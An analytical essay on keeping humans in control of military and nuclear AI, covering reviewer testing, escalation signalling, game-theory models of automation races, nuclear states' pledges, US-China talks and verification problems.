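Scholars who try to define "meaningful human control" list more requirements. Roff and Moyes, cited by E-International Relations, also require predictable, reliable and transparent technology and someone who is accountable. E-International Relations adds that nobody has said how much of each is enough. An army could test its reviewers without settling the definition, much as airport security services test screeners by projecting pictures of guns onto X-rays of real bags. During exercises, it could slip known errors, such as a school labelled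 as a barracks, into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Counting refusals alone would reveal little, since reviewers who never refuse may be careless or may have excellent software.

### People approved staff work before AI

Defenders of these systems reply that commanders have always approved work they could not check. A general who signed a target list in 1991 had not studied the photographs and relied on analysts he had never met. If Albergotti's sources are right, Minab was a failure of this old kind. Nobody demanded that officers reconstruct the reasoning of a staff of thousands, so it makes little sense to demand that they reconstruct a program's.

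The reply is right that human approval was often thin before, but that is not a very convincing reason to accept thin approval now. A general could ask the analyst how old the photograph was, and an analyst with doubts could raise them unasked. Analysts also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a flaw in one program can affect every target it handles. Even a large staff could propose only so many targets in a day. When software removes that limit, the number of approvals rises, and the people who might have objected are no longer there. Showing whether the old staff did better overall would require a comparison of error rates.

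The United States may be unable to make that comparison. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Yet Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had relied on AI. If that is so, the Pentagon can't tell whether its reviewers catch a larger share of the software's mistakes than they used to catch of the staff's.

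### What a rival learns from a signature

If a government can't establish how its own strike happened, it can't explain the strike to a rival. A person who approves every action the computer recommends never exercises restraint, and their approval shows nothing about what the government wants.

Suppose targeting software mistakes a rival's early warning radar for an ordinary air-defence site, and the strike goes ahead. The rival fears that this is the first step toward a nuclear attack. Before the strike, it put the chance that its opponent wanted nuclear war at 20 per cent. If a careful review would stop nine out of ten such strikes, but only when the government did not want to escalate, the rival should raise its estimate to 71 per cent. If the reviewers approve everything, the strike is no evidence of the government's intentions, and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

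The worst combination is a nominal review that the rival believes is real. The rival would then infer 71 per cent from what was only a software error. A government that insists a human always decides makes its machines' mistakes look deliberate. In that respect, nominal review is more dangerous than a system everyone knows is automatic, because the rival could allow for a fault in the automatic one. Nominal review also lacks the advantage claimed for automated threats, because a rival may still hope that the person will refuse.

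The same weakness can affect nuclear decisions even if no machine has the authority to launch. Agahi warns that AI-generated assessments could influence officials who don't see what the assessments left out or how uncertain they were. In 1983, Petrov had a reason from outside the system to doubt the satellite warning, and he could wait for the radar. A president with six minutes to respond and a single summary, compiled by software from every sensor, would have full legal authority over the launch but very little basis for doubting the summary.

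## Whether rival states can agree to keep humans in charge

A government could give its president more than six minutes to decide by dropping plans for an immediate counterattack, and could give its target reviewers more time by striking fewer targets a day. Both steps are harder to take if a rival might use them to gain an advantage. The two governments could agree that both will hold back, but whether the agreement lasted would depend largely on what each stood to gain by breaking it.

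### Two versions of the race

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep humans in charge of a type of weapon or automate it. The table gives one state's payoffs in invented numbers, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | The rival keeps humans | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps humans | 10 | 0 |
| The state automates, and a head start is worth a lot | 14 | 4 |
| The state automates, and a head start is worth little | 8 | 4 |

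If both states automate, neither gains an edge and both have more accidents, so each gets a payoff of 4 instead of 10. A state that keeps humans while its rival automates gets 0, because its forces are slower. The two versions of the game differ only in the payoff from automating alone.

When a head start is worth a lot, a state scores 4 more by automating, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore automate and get 4 each, though each would get 10 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state would automate even if it were certain that its rival would not, so inspections alone can't make the agreement hold.

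When automating first brings little advantage, each state prefers to keep humans in charge if its rival does, and to automate if its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. For example, keeping humans might be worth 10 to a state if its rival also keeps them and 0 if the rival automates, while automating is worth 8 if the rival keeps humans and 4 if both automate. With these values, a state does better by keeping humans only if the chance that its rival will keep them is above two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 50 per cent will automate, even if both governments would rather keep humans in charge.

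Fairly poor verification can help in the assurance game. Suppose inspectors watch an exercise that a force under human control always passes and an automated force passes 40 per cent of the time by faking human control. A pass raises the state's estimate that its rival keeps humans in charge from 50 to 71 per cent, which is enough for the state to do the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if each state will automate once it catches the other cheating. Over ten years, a state that keeps the agreement gets a payoff of 100. A cheater gets 50 if its rival finds out after one year and responds, but more than 100 if it stays hidden for more than six years. Even quick detection won't deter a state that can use its head start to win a war in the first year.

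### Which game states are in

To find out which version applies, governments would need to know how much a head start is worth. They could run exercises between automated units and units with human operators, and count how often each side wins and how often the automated units hit the wrong target. They would also need to estimate how quickly a rival could copy the technology. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that weapons with AI targeting cause unexpected escalation and are unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, and that both problems threaten military effectiveness. If so, a state that automates alone gains less than it expects.

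Whether rival states can agree to keep humans in charge probably depends on the task. A navy will automate its defences against fast missiles whatever its rivals do, because its crews can't react in time. A state whose missile submarines would survive a first strike gains little from an automatic launch order, so it may prefer human control without any agreement, even if its rival automates. A weaker state that fears losing its leaders may decide differently, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect a ban on automated launches. If one state prefers to automate whatever its rival does (a prisoner's dilemma), and the rival prefers human control only if the first state keeps it too (an assurance game), the first will automate and the second will follow.

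Beliefs about the rival matter too. In an assurance game, a state can start a race by convincing its rival that one has begun. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Xiao observes that Washington's AI Action Plan emphasises "winning the AI race" against China, and that the United States has tightened export controls and restricted technology transfers. Both observations fit an assurance game, but they concern AI competition in general, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons.

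### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| State | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | How much of the informing a person must do |
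| France (2022, with the United States and Britain) | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| Britain (2022) | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | What political control requires |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | What else a machine may do |
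| China (2024, with the United States) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Who or what prepares the decision |
| India (2026) | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | The same |
| Pakistan (undated) | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Its own procedures |

North Korea and Israel have made no such promise. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it can't easily promise how it would control them. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law offers little assurance of human control, although "automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders.

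The most important difference in wording is whether a statement covers only the decision or also the actions that inform it. The American, French and British statement of 2022 covers those actions, so a warning that no person had checked would arguably break it. The Chinese and Indian statements cover only the decision, as does the version that the US Congress passed for fiscal year 2025, which requires "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A leader could satisfy these narrower versions while approving whatever option the software ranked first.

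This gap matters now because armed forces already use AI to prepare such information. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the remark in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

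Russia had made no public commitment of this kind when Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British MPs about an automated Russian threat in October 2024. It has since made one, but the wording would allow the version of Perimeter in which officers in a bunker make the final choice.

States have not agreed on what terms such as "human control" mean. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found limited clarity about national positions and even about such basic terms. Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control. By July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association,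 the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### From Biden and Xi to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met on November 16, 2024. Both governments published the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. China raised AI in general terms when Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but there had been no further talks by May 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

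At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight results of that summit, none of which concerns human control of weapons. Xi did tell Trump that the two countries should maintain human control over AI in general, according to the official Chinese account (Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026).

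Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of "SI", or superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the interview:

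- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single truck, but the other two probably would not. Bessent didn't define "major", and a thousand small strikes could add up to a campaign without any of them counting as major. "Involved" is weaker than "approves", since an officer who switches on a swarm is involved in everything it does afterwards. The third version covers only the launch of an operation, so machines could run the rest of it.

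China described the meeting in more general terms, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Voice of America reported that the military agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also rejected global rules on AI at the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

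The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. That evidence is mainly a television interview with Bessent, an American official. Xi's call for human control is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it.

### Conventional weapons

Bessent's first version is stricter than the Pentagon's rules. Directive 3000.09, the 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires only "appropriate" human judgment, not a human in the loop. A commander who decides when and where to release a weapon may meet that standard even if the weapon then picks its own targets. President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive, and the new version may drop even that wording.

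The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic concerned the same gap. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of Claude, which could include fully autonomous lethal weapons because the department's own policy allows them. The demand shows that the department would not let a supplier set a stricter limit than its own, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for such weapons. Kimball doesn't trust national policies, which a new government can change, or the leaders of AI companies to provide the limits, and wants legislation and international agreements instead.

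International talks have produced little. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. In July 2026 Kimball reported that the major military powers had generally resisted binding rules. Separate "informal exchanges" on military AI, which the General Assembly requested in 2025, were also inconclusive.

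Voluntary efforts have weakened. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI. Its first draft called for human control over nuclear use, but the published version left this out. Kimball says that diplomacy to promote it has stalled under Trump. A second effort, the REAIM summits, has been held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. In 2024 the United States endorsed the Seoul summit's document, which included human control over nuclear weapons. In 2026 the United States and China both declined to join the A Coruña declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, although China's delegate spoke there in favour of "human-centered" military AI.

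### Why a human in the loop is hard to verify

States know how to check some military promises. Kimball proposes that the five long-established nuclear powers freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have 96 between them. Each state could monitor such a freeze with its own satellites, because silos, submarines and bombers are large and take years to build.

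A satellite can't show whether an operator approved an attack. The same patrol boat can attack with or without human approval, and its owner can change the setting after inspectors leave. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but they would also learn how to defeat the weapon, and the next update could make their findings obsolete. Even if they found an operator at every screen, they would still have to find out whether operators ever refused to approve an attack.

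Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI in general is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that researchers still measure its abilities poorly. Kritski and Almeida (2026) add in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that those abilities change very quickly and that civilian companies develop much of the technology.

### What the 2026 proposals offer instead

Most recent proposals try to make human control easier to build into equipment and routines, without asking a rival to prove that someone in a control room is thinking. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps toward nuclear escalation. In the July speech, Kimball suggested several specific measures:

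- States would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority.
- They would not use AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new nuclear targets during a war.
- They would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.
- They would move away from plans that call for a prompt nuclear counterattack.

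Engineers can check a physical separation between two systems more easily than a software setting, and a state would need more time to undo it. But no government is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its launch centres, so each would mostly be checking itself. Separation also can't stop an official from carrying a false warning from one system to the other. A ban on using AI to choose targets would be even harder to check, because a list of targets looks the same whether a person or an AI compiled it.

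Dropping prompt counterattack works differently, because it makes speed less valuable. If neither state plans to respond within minutes, a state gains less by automating alone, and its payoff falls from 14 in the first game toward the 8 in the second. A rival could see part of the change, such as missiles at lower readiness. But the states most tempted to automate are the least likely to accept this change, because they fear losing their missiles while they wait.

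Other proposals aim to improve talks. Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi extend the 2024 pledge to other nuclear powers and tell their officials to work out the details, including verification. CNAS recommends that experts on both sides take over the discussion of AI in nuclear operations. A more modest effort has been running since 2019, when the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing first brought American and Chinese specialists together for unofficial talks. Each team wrote its own list of definitions so that the other would know what it meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. This work is slow, but a promise of "human control" does little if the two sides understand the words differently.

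The incident channel could help a government find out whether a rival ordered a threatening act, which verification can't establish in time. If an unmanned boat turned its targeting radar on a frigate, the frigate's government could ask within minutes whether anyone had ordered it. The boat's owner might call it a malfunction even if someone had, so the answer would be more credible if the owner also switched off the radar and withdrew the boat.

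### Whether pledges bind only the cautious

A sceptic can argue that these promises restrain only governments that would have kept humans in charge anyway. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can make the promise and automate in secret, or refuse to make it, as North Korea has. This objection is very strong in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state that trusts a false promise gets a payoff of 0 when it could have had 4 by automating.

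The objection has some merit even in the assurance game. A state that plans to automate gets a payoff of 8 if its rival keeps humans and 4 if its rival automates too. It therefore wants its rival to keep humans, which gives it an incentive to make the same promise as an honest state.

Defenders reply that pledges shape procedures and expectations. The American pledge has survived a change of administration. The Biden administration wrote it into its nuclear strategy in 2022, Congress adopted a narrower version for fiscal year 2025, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, even though it rejected much of Biden's AI policy. Officials who design a new command system now have a standard that two administrations and Congress have endorsed. In 2022 Britain urged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments, and most have since done so. But none of the seven statements shows a state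 giving up a system it wanted, so whether pledges affect what states build remains unproven.

A small increase in a state's confidence that its rival will show restraint can change its decision. In the assurance game above, a state will automate if it thinks the chance of restraint is 60 per cent, but not if it thinks the chance is 70 per cent. A pledge backed by published procedures might raise confidence by that much, even if it would never persuade a government determined to automate.

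A simple promise is also easier to agree on. "No machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" is as simple as "no gas", Schelling's example from the Second World War. "No major military action without human involvement" is closer to "some gas", because each government would have to guess what the other counts as major and how much involvement is enough.
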